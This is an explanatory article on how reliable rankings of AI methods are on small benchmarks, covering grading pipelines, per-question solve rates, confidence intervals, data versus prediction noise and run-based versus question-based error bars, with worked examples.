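# How reliable are comparisons of many methods on a small benchmark?

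## What does a table of methods on a small benchmark report?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with reference answers or tests, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each system answers every question, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and a table ranks the systems by the share they got right. Small benchmarks have between a few dozen and about a thousand questions, usually hard ones. Each row of the table is a *method*, which can be a model, a prompt, an agent system (a model plus software that lets it work through many steps with tools) or some combination of these.

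People tend to read such tables from the top down. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" habit, in which developers print the leading score in bold and often don't test whether the lead could be due to chance. Judging that requires some knowledge of how the score was produced.

### From question to score

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes how the firm scores a model's answer to a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. The prompt contains the question, the four options and an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: A". The model may write several paragraphs of chemistry and then "Answer: C". A program then performs *extraction*, which means finding the final answer in the output. It first looks for the word "Answer", a colon and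 a letter. If it finds nothing, it tries eight looser patterns one at a time, including a boxed letter and a lone letter at the end. If a pattern matches more than once, the program keeps the last match, because models sometimes correct themselves midway. It then compares the extracted letter with the *answer key*, the stored list of reference answers. The method scores 1 if the letter matches the key and 0 otherwise.

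Open-ended answers need a more flexible grader. For HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gives a second language model the question, the response and the reference answer. That model extracts the final answer from the response and judges whether it matches the reference answer. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. A score of 1 therefore means that the response agrees with the reference answer, which may itself be wrong.

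In FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, a method has to submit a short Python function that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a method scores 0 if its answer is wrong and also if it submits no answer, for instance because it reached the limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The score therefore doesn't show whether the method answered wrongly or didn't answer.

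Coding benchmarks often have no reference answer to match. In SWE-bench Verified, a method receives a code repository and a description of a real bug, and must edit the code to fix it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two groups of automatic tests then check the edit. Tests that failed before the original developers' repair must now pass, and tests that passed before it must still pass. The method scores 1 only if every test in both groups passes.

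Whatever the grader, the marks end up in a *score matrix*, a grid with a row for each question and a column for each method or run. If $s_i$ is the mark on question $i$ and there are $n$ questions, the method's *accuracy* is the average of its column:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A *run* is one pass over the benchmark, with one output per question. Some evaluators do several runs and average all the marks. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, so each score is an average of 198 marks. Those marks still come from only 66 different tasks, so a method that is unusually good at one task benefits from it in all three runs.

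Even the $n$ in the formula can differ between rows. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 did not run reliably on its machines. According to the page, the developers of GPT-5 used 477 tasks and those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 used 489. A method that solves 300 tasks scores 62.9% out of 477 and 60.0% out of 500, so a table that mixes published scores can show a gap of almost three points between methods that solved the same number of tasks.

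### Accuracy over many questions, solve rate on one

"62% accurate" can mean that a method got 62% of the questions right, which is accuracy in the sense above. It can also mean that the method has a 62% chance of getting one particular question right in a fresh run. This probability is the method's *solve rate* on that question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their solve rates are often strictly between 0 and 1.

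Miller writes the relation as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the solve rate on question $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of that run, which averages out to zero. If the solve rate is 0.7, the mark will be 1 (luck of +0.3) seven times in ten and 0 (luck of −0.7) the other three. No single mark can equal 0.7.

Methods with very different solve rates on individual questions can have the same accuracy in the table. One method might always solve 124 of 200 questions and never solve the other 76, while another has a solve rate of 0.62 on every question. Both have an expected accuracy of 62%. On a second run, the first method would get the same mark on every question, while the second would get a different mark on about 94 of the 200, since each mark differs between two runs with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38.

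Real methods fall between these extremes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post describes two runs of the model GPT-5 Pro on the hardest tier, which then had 48 problems. Each run solved six, or 13%, but together they solved eight different problems. The runs therefore shared four successes, and each had two of its own. (One run used the web app and the other the evaluator's own software, so luck may not explain all of the difference.)

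The intended use determines which of the two quantities matters. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts. When the score required consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. The second figure is more relevant to someone who plans to give a model the same kind of task every day.

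### Four statistical terms

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an accuracy $p$ from one run on $n$ independently chosen questions, it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A method that answers 124 of 200 questions correctly has $p = 0.62$ and a standard error of 0.034 (3.4 percentage points). This standard error treats the 200 questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, as Miller does. It includes both *data noise*, the variation in score between equally good sets of questions, and *prediction noise*, the variation between runs on the same questions. In Miller's invented example of a 5,000-question benchmark, a score of 65.5% has a standard error of only 0.7 points.

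A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For an accuracy of 62% on 200 questions, it goes from 55.3% to 68.7%. If many evaluators each drew a fresh set of questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. For example, someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the coin is fair. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05.

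*Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose the coin is heavily biased and lands heads 80% of the time. Ten tosses give a significant result only if at least nine land on the same side, which happens about 38% of the time with this coin. The test's power is therefore 38%, and it will usually miss even this large bias. Researchers planning a study commonly aim for 80% power. A small benchmark can also miss a real difference between methods, so "no significant difference" may just mean that there were too few questions.

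### Why hard benchmarks are small

More questions would shrink the standard error, and nobody disputes that. The trouble is what each one costs.

Experts have to write the questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and reviewed by attorneys at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and Epoch AI estimates that the hardest take several days, so checking a proposed answer is also slow. The June 2026 revision of the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

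Vetting then removes much of the material that experts or the internet supplied. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one. The screening removed 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests, and the final 500 came from the roughly 540 that remained. GPQA Diamond keeps 198 of the original 448 questions, those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* ended up with 2,500 questions, according to its Scale AI page, after the removal of errors reported by the public and questions that a web search could easily answer. HLE-Diamond cuts this to 1,000.

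Benchmarks also shrink as AI improves, because questions that every leading model solves no longer distinguish those models. CritPt v2, a set of 70 research problems in physics, has a hard subset of 40. The subset leaves out the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions | What a method must produce | Value of one question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
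| FrontierMath v2, Tiers 1–3 | 295 | A mathematical answer, as code | 0.34 |
| FrontierMath v2, Tier 4 | 43 | The same, for harder problems | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | 0.51 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A code change that passes the tests | 0.20 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | A short final answer | 0.10 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | A task completed on the command line | 1.5 |
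| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | A number, formula or function | 2.5 |

The FrontierMath counts include twelve public problems. Epoch AI normally reports scores on only the private ones, which leaves 285 and 41 problems in the two sets. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because leading models had saturated it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that contamination (benchmark material in the models' training data) has increased and therefore recommends a successor.

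Running a benchmark on agent systems is expensive, so many rows in agent tables report a single run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass with three leading models, which ranges from $715 to $935 on SWE-bench Verified and reaches $2,270 on SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark with images. At the SWE-bench Verified prices, comparing six methods with five runs each would cost about $21,000 to $28,000. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, where the team skipped one model because it expected a bill of about $20,000.

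### A running example

The following invented case has typical proportions. Six methods, A to F, answer the same 200 questions once each, which gives a score matrix of 200 rows and six columns. Method A gets 124 right (62%) and method B gets 114 (57%). The published table would show A five points ahead. The two columns of the matrix contain more than that:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
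| **A right** | 99 | 25 | 124 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 61 | 76 |
| **Total** | 114 | 86 | 200 |

Methods A and B were both right on 99 questions and both wrong on 61. A's lead comes entirely from the other 40, the *discordant questions*, which one method got right and the other got wrong. A got 25 of these right and B got 15, so A leads by ten questions, or five percentage points.

Those ten questions could mislead in three ways. First, the difference could be due to chance. Each method ran once, on one set of 200 questions. A second run or a different set might have split the discordant questions 20 to 20, or put B ahead.

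Grading could also have produced the lead. If B solved ten more problems than it was credited with, but wrote the answers in a form that the extraction program could not read or the grader wrongly rejected, the two methods are level and the lead reflects only B's formatting. Repeating the run would not help, because B would probably format its answers the same way again.

The answer key could also contain errors. Suppose the reference answer to one of A's 25 questions is wrong, A gave the same wrong answer, and B gave the correct one. Correcting the key takes a point from A and gives one to B, which narrows the gap by two points. Five such questions out of 200 would erase the lead.

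## How much does one result on one question show?

If we ran methods A and B from the running example again, some of their marks on the 40 discordant questions would probably change. That makes A's lead less certain, and it weakens a statement such as "A can solve question 17 and B can't" even more, because that statement is based on only two marks.

The newest models still vary in this way. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 engineering questions in each of three runs. GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them every time, although the confidence intervals for the two models' first-run scores overlapped.

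### Why the same method gets a different mark

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random, so two runs on the same question usually diverge within a few words. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

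One result on one question shows little, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs for each of twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the gap. On one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had the same first 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

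Rounding explains how this can happen. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, that is enough to change the word, which then affects everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such numerical effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

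The user of a commercial service can't control the order of addition. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip groups its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the same request can give different results in different batches, even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch.

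Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest mathematics questions, varies with hardware and batch size. They ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or almost three questions. With a 32-bit format, accuracy did not vary. The accuracy of two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than two points even in the 16-bit format.

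An agent's score also depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits, where the success rate was 6 points higher. One task required fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models began by installing standard Python packages, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Those that wrote the mathematics from scratch avoided the problem. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the RAM added only 1.54 points.

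Outside providers cause failures too. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* ran open models on GPQA Diamond through many companies' servers. Some servers refused requests because of rate limits, some returned cut-off answers, and a few responses hit a ten-minute time limit. Errors that remained after three retries counted as wrong answers, although Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran the same small models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 accuracy differed by up to 8 points between clusters.

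Some of these causes persist from run to run. A memory limit that stops an installation today will probably stop it tomorrow, so repeated runs on the same machine won't reveal the problem. A solve rate therefore describes how a method performs in a particular setup.

Prompt wording can also change the solve rate itself, though the evidence for large effects is weaker than it used to be, at least on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. On 198 questions those differences were not statistically significant, and repeats of a single setup varied by about as much. Agents are more sensitive, and changing the agent software, which brings its own prompts and tools, moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

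Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran nine models on short contests, 20 times each with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, with the largest values on AIME 2024 and the 40-question AMC 2023. Averaging several outputs per question reduces these swings but doesn't eliminate them. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one model scored between 20.4% and 23.3% over six such averaged evaluations on AIME 2025.

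Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software and gives partial credit, one agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though every run started from the same state.

### A mark as a coin toss

Within a fixed setup, each mark is like the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability $u$, the method's solve rate on that question. Two independent runs disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the other way round, so

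$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = u(1-u) + (1-u)u = 2u(1-u)$$

The chance that two independent runs of a method on the same question get different marks is 50% for a solve rate of 0.5, 18% for 0.9 and 2% for 0.99. A repeat that gives the same mark is therefore weak evidence of stability, since a method that solves the question only half the time would still get the same mark twice in half of such pairs.

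A handful of runs doesn't pin the solve rate down either. The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few tosses. After one success in one run, for example, it gives a standard error of zero. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. If a method succeeded in a fraction $\hat u$ of $k$ runs, the 95% Wilson interval contains every value of $u$ that satisfies

$$|\hat u - u| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{k}}$$

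In words, it keeps each solve rate that would make the observed fraction unsurprising.

| Successes | Runs | 95% Wilson interval for the solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 30% to 95% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% to 43% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 12 | 16 | 51% to 90% |
| 75 | 100 | 66% to 82% |

Three successes in four runs suggest that a method usually solves the question, but a method that fails two times in three could also produce that result.

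Comparing two methods on one question takes more runs still. To detect a difference between solve rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$k \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[u_1(1-u_1)+u_2(1-u_2)]}{(u_1-u_2)^2}$$

runs. For solve rates of 50% and 70% this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs of each method. Hardly anyone runs an expensive agent 90 times on one task, so most published tables can't support a claim of this kind.

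### How solve rates vary across a benchmark

The chance that a mark will change depends on the question's solve rate, so the number of changes across a benchmark depends on how many questions have middling solve rates. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied this using data that included about 1,000 outputs per question from each model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. With that many outputs, the fraction correct is close to the true solve rate.

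Wang found that solve rates roughly follow a *Beta distribution* with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the method's accuracy. Its density is proportional to

$$u^{p-1}(1-u)^{-p}$$

This curve is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle. For a method with 50% accuracy, it puts about 20% of the questions below a solve rate of 0.1, 20% above 0.9, and 60% in between. The weak models in the MATH-500 data had solve rates above zero even on most of the questions they nearly always failed.

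The model gives a simple estimate of how many marks will change. The distribution has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/2$. The average of $u^2$ is therefore $p^2 + p(1-p)/2$, and the average of $u(1-u)$ is $p(1-p)/2$. Doubling this gives the expected share of questions on which two runs disagree:

$$E[2u(1-u)] = p(1-p)$$

For method A, with 62% accuracy, that is 23.6%, or about 47 of the 200 questions. A and B disagreed on 40. Two runs of A could easily differ on that many, so the 25 questions that A got right and B got wrong don't show that the methods have different strengths.

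The same model says how much one mark is worth to someone who already knows the method's accuracy. After $s$ successes in $k$ runs, the expected solve rate on that question is

$$\frac{p+s}{1+k}$$

If A gets a question right once, its expected solve rate on that question rises from 62% to 81%. If it gets the question wrong, the rate falls to 31%. One result is therefore informative, but A would solve almost a third of the questions it failed if it were run again.

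How well does this fit other data? For 30 questions, the model predicts a standard deviation between runs of 6.4 points at an accuracy of 52.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with that accuracy on AIME 2024. For a smaller model at 28.7% the prediction is 5.8, and they measured 4.8. The agents of Bjarnason and colleagues fit less well:

| Agent | Accuracy | Solved in all five runs: measured (predicted) | Solved in none of five: measured (predicted) |
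|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% (13.1%) | 47.1% (40.9%) |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% (38.4%) | 23.8% (14.4%) |

Both agents were more consistent than the Beta model predicts, especially the stronger one. This agrees with Wang's own observations that better models have more of their solve rates near 0 or 1, and that some questions may have a solve rate of exactly zero for every model. For strong agents, $p(1-p)$ may therefore overestimate the disagreement.

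Wang also lists exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a method that guesses among four options has a solve rate of 25% on every question, so two of its runs disagree on 37.5% of the questions, twice what the Beta model gives. Two SWE-bench entries from a system called SWE-Fixer did not fit the trend because the system chose between outputs with a deterministic filter instead of drawing a fresh output, as another system would. Llama models were more repeatable than expected when run on the serving software vLLM, probably because of faulty settings. Distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, tended to have middling solve rates on more questions than other models of equal accuracy.

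### Claims that rest on single marks

Papers often mention questions that "only our method" solved. Suppose that six identical methods, each with 60% accuracy and solve rates that follow the Beta model, answer 200 questions once. On average, exactly one of the six will solve about 20 of the questions. Each method would be the only one to solve about three questions, and its developers could write a case study about them even though the methods are equally good. The number would be smaller if the methods were more consistent, but not zero.

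Many more runs can settle such a claim. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) compares a small mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, with a version that had further training, using 4,096 outputs from each on every AIME question. On question 8 of AIME 2026, the trained version was right 74 times and the original was never right. The difference is real, but the trained version's solve rate is still only 1.8%, so it would need about 38 runs for an even chance of solving the question at least once.

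On question 15 of AIME 2025, the trained version had six correct answers and the original had none. On question 22 of AIME 2026, the original had six and the trained version had none. If two methods had equal solve rates and six successes between them, all six would come from the same method about 3% of the time. That would be suggestive for a question chosen in advance, but these examples were selected from two years of the contest. Blind guessing is also a plausible explanation, since random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would match the right answer about four times in 4,096 attempts. A check of 239 outputs with correct final answers found wrong reasoning in 96.7% of them, including all six of the original model's successes on question 22.

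Lists of unsolved questions have the opposite weakness, because they can include questions that the methods sometimes solve. A question with a solve rate of 10% has a 59% chance of going unsolved in five runs. In the example of six identical methods, about 30 of the 200 questions would go unsolved, and a second run of each method would solve about ten of those. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured this variation in a real model by drawing 128 outputs for each AIME 2024 question and dividing them into 16 groups of eight. The share of questions with at least one success in a group averaged 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the number of "unsolved" questions typically varied by one or two from group to group.

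Some questions stay unsolved however many times they are run because they are broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Eight had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach, nine depended on outside software that had changed, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. After the repairs, several tasks that no system had solved were solved at least once, and none remained unsolved.

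Difficulty labels are safer when they require many models to agree. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed a task as "saturated" only if every latest-generation model, in all families, solved it five times out of five. A single model could do that with a solve rate as low as 57%, but if several models do it, the task is very unlikely to be hard. However, this kind of rule can leave easy questions in the benchmark. CritPt v2 used a similar rule, with seven models and five attempts each. If all seven had a solve rate of 95% on a question, the chance of 35 successes in a row would be only 17%, so a question that easy would usually stay in the hard subset. A "hard" label based on a few runs of a single model is less reliable, since a method that fails five times out of five may still have a solve rate of 40%.

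### When one success is enough

A single success is strong evidence of an ability if a method without that ability would almost never succeed. Wang remarks, for example, that nobody would object to a sample size of one if the result were a correct proof of an important open problem. One correct answer to a four-option question is much weaker evidence, because guessing works a quarter of the time.

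Even then, the success shows only that the solve rate is above zero. The method may have needed a thousand attempts, and another method might do as well with some luck. A failure shows almost nothing, because everyone expected it. Wang therefore argues that very hard questions don't make up for a small benchmark. If the questions are as hard as famous open problems, nearly every run will solve none of them. If methods solve a fair number of them, success is no longer astonishing, and the ordinary statistics of coin tosses apply.

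This holds even if nobody can guess the answers. Suppose a system tosses a coin for each question in the running example and submits either A's output or B's. It would always get the 99 questions that both solved and, on average, 20 of the 40 that only one of them solved. Its score would average 119, with a standard deviation of about three questions.

Wang suggests collecting more information from each question on small, hard benchmarks. An interviewer who gives a candidate one difficult problem watches them solve it and asks about the steps, which also helps reveal a memorised answer. But an agent may work on a benchmark question for hours and have only a 0 or 1 recorded.

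## How far can an accuracy on a few hundred questions be off?

An accuracy averages many marks, so much of the luck in the individual marks cancels out. The remaining luck still matters because leading methods often have similar scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that four leading models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks. If each score came from a single run, its 95% confidence interval would extend about eight points to either side.

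### Where the standard error comes from

Suppose an evaluator draws a question at random from a large pool and a method answers it once. The mark is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is the average squared distance from $p$:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent marks add up, so the total of $n$ marks has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error from the first section, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far to either side:

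| Questions | Half-width at 50% accuracy, in points | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A score of 50% on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many questions.

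The formula holds for marks of 0 or 1 from a single run. Partial credit and averages over several runs give scores between 0 and 1, which vary less. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated it this way for their benchmark of 100 coding tasks, with partial credit and five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Pass/fail marks from one run with the same average would give plus or minus 9.2 points. Miller points out that the report on the Llama 3 models used $p(1-p)$ even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

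### Splitting the noise in two

The variance $p(1-p)$ combines data noise and prediction noise. If a method has solve rate $u$ on a question, the luck of the run gives its mark a variance of $u(1-u)$. The solve rate itself also differs between questions. Since $p$ is the average of $u$,

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(u)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{E[u(1-u)]}_{\text{prediction}} = (E[u^2]-p^2) + (p-E[u^2]) = p(1-p)$$

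This is the *law of total variance* applied to marks of 0 and 1. If an evaluator averages $K$ runs per question, only the prediction part shrinks:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u) + E[u(1-u)]/K}{n}}$$

Under the Beta model from the previous section, the two parts of the variance are equal, so more runs could lower method A's standard error from 3.4 points to 2.4 at best.

One run can't separate the two parts, but two can. Let $\hat u_i$ be the fraction of $K$ runs in which the method got question $i$ right. The estimates are

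$$\text{prediction variance} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat u_i(1-\hat u_i)$$

$$\text{data variance} \approx \mathrm{Var}(\hat u_i) - \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}$$

Both contain a correction for small $K$. The factor $K/(K-1)$ is needed because a few runs lie closer to their own average than to the true solve rate. The subtraction removes the differences between the fractions $\hat u_i$ that luck alone would produce, even if all questions were equally hard.

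Suppose we run method A twice on its 200 questions, and it gets 100 right both times, 48 right once and 52 wrong both times. Its accuracy is again 62%. Each of the 48 questions contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the first sum, so the prediction variance is 24/200 = 0.12. The variance of the fractions is 0.1756, and subtracting 0.12/2 leaves a data variance of 0.1156. The two variances add up to 0.2356, which is 0.62 × 0.38, as it should be. Without the subtraction, the data variance would be about 50% too high.

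More questions don't remove this error, because it has the same direction on every question. Wang tested the estimates for the difference between two models on MATH-500, with five runs per question. Without the correction, the estimated data variance was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Some evaluators estimate prediction noise directly from the standard deviation of the $K$ overall scores, but this discards most of the information. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions with a solve rate of 0.5. The variance estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate. Its typical error was about 70% of the true value, compared with 3% for the question-by-question estimate.

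In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. For the median model, data noise made up about 74% of the variance of a single run, well above the 50% under the Beta model. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. However, they ran most of the models at a low temperature of 0.3, which affects data noise's share of the variance.

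### Why a lower temperature doesn't remove the noise

Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against doing this to get a more precise score. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions in a single token, and at temperature 1 its solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

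At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every solve rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, which leaves a single run exactly as noisy as before. Repeated runs no longer reduce the variance, whereas at the original temperature they could have cut it to 1/12.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the accuracy, in which case the evaluator would be measuring a different method. In Miller's second example, where solve rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it raises the accuracy from 67% to 75% and makes the data variance about five times as large.

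Measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show the same trade-off. Wang compared pairs of models at two temperatures. Most of the noise in their differences was data noise at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total noise was similar.

Miller describes one way to eliminate prediction noise without changing the method. If the model answers in a single token, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This doesn't work for methods that write out their reasoning before answering, as most methods in current tables do.

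### Is the error bar for these questions or for an ability?

If data noise is most of the noise, it matters a great deal whether an error bar includes it. Terminal-Bench's doesn't. Its intervals describe only how much the score varies between runs on the same tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues give the formula for five runs with overall scores $S_1$ to $S_5$:

$$1.96 \times \frac{\mathrm{std}(S_1,\ldots,S_5)}{\sqrt 5}$$

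They computed this interval for seven models, alongside one that treats the 100 tasks as a sample:

| Model | Score | Interval over tasks | Interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
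| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

At the top of the table, the intervals over runs for Opus 5.5 (65.4% to 69.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (62.2% to 65.2%) do not overlap, but their intervals over tasks overlap widely.

Wang calls the run-based intervals incorrect for most benchmarks, because people use a benchmark to learn about an ability and the particular questions are incidental. Suppose two models answer the same 100 true/false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every repeat gives the same scores, so the run-based error bars have zero width. But if each model is right on a random half of all such questions, its score has a standard deviation of five across different sets of 100, so a lead of two could easily be due to chance. Wang accepts run-based intervals when the questions themselves are the goal, as with a driving theory test that has a published question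 list or a set of important open problems.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, puts more weight on the question set being fixed. Anyone who repeats a published benchmark will use the same questions, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. Ye considers this view appropriate for comparing two models on the same problems, among other uses. In the extreme case, a method always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50% in every run, but on 100 questions the usual formula gives an interval from 40% to 60%, which is far too wide as a statement about those particular questions.

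Another argument for the fixed-set view is that hardly any benchmark is a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, which is every such problem from a certain period, and they call the idea of a larger population an idealisation. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were hard for current models. An interval over questions describes, at best, how the score would vary across other sets built in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between such sets and a user's own work.

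The run-based interval is still not a good guide to ability, since it leaves out even the variation between similar sets. But on the fixed-set view, both intervals can be right about different claims. There is good evidence that Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on these 100 tasks, but not that it is better at tasks like these. The paired test explained in the next section doesn't settle the second claim either. A team that reruns its own test suite after every software update may need only the first kind of claim. Someone choosing a model for new work needs the second, and so needs an interval that includes data noise.

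Even for the fixed set, five overall scores are too few for a reliable interval. Claude Fable 5.1 has by far the narrowest run-based interval in the table, at ±0.4, although its scores varied more from run to run within a task than any other model's. Vrdoljak and colleagues say this variation averages out across tasks, but the average within-task spread of 16.9 points implies an interval of about ±1.5 even after averaging over 100 tasks and five runs. The five overall scores were probably close together by chance. Using Student's t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from so few values, would also widen the interval by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78.

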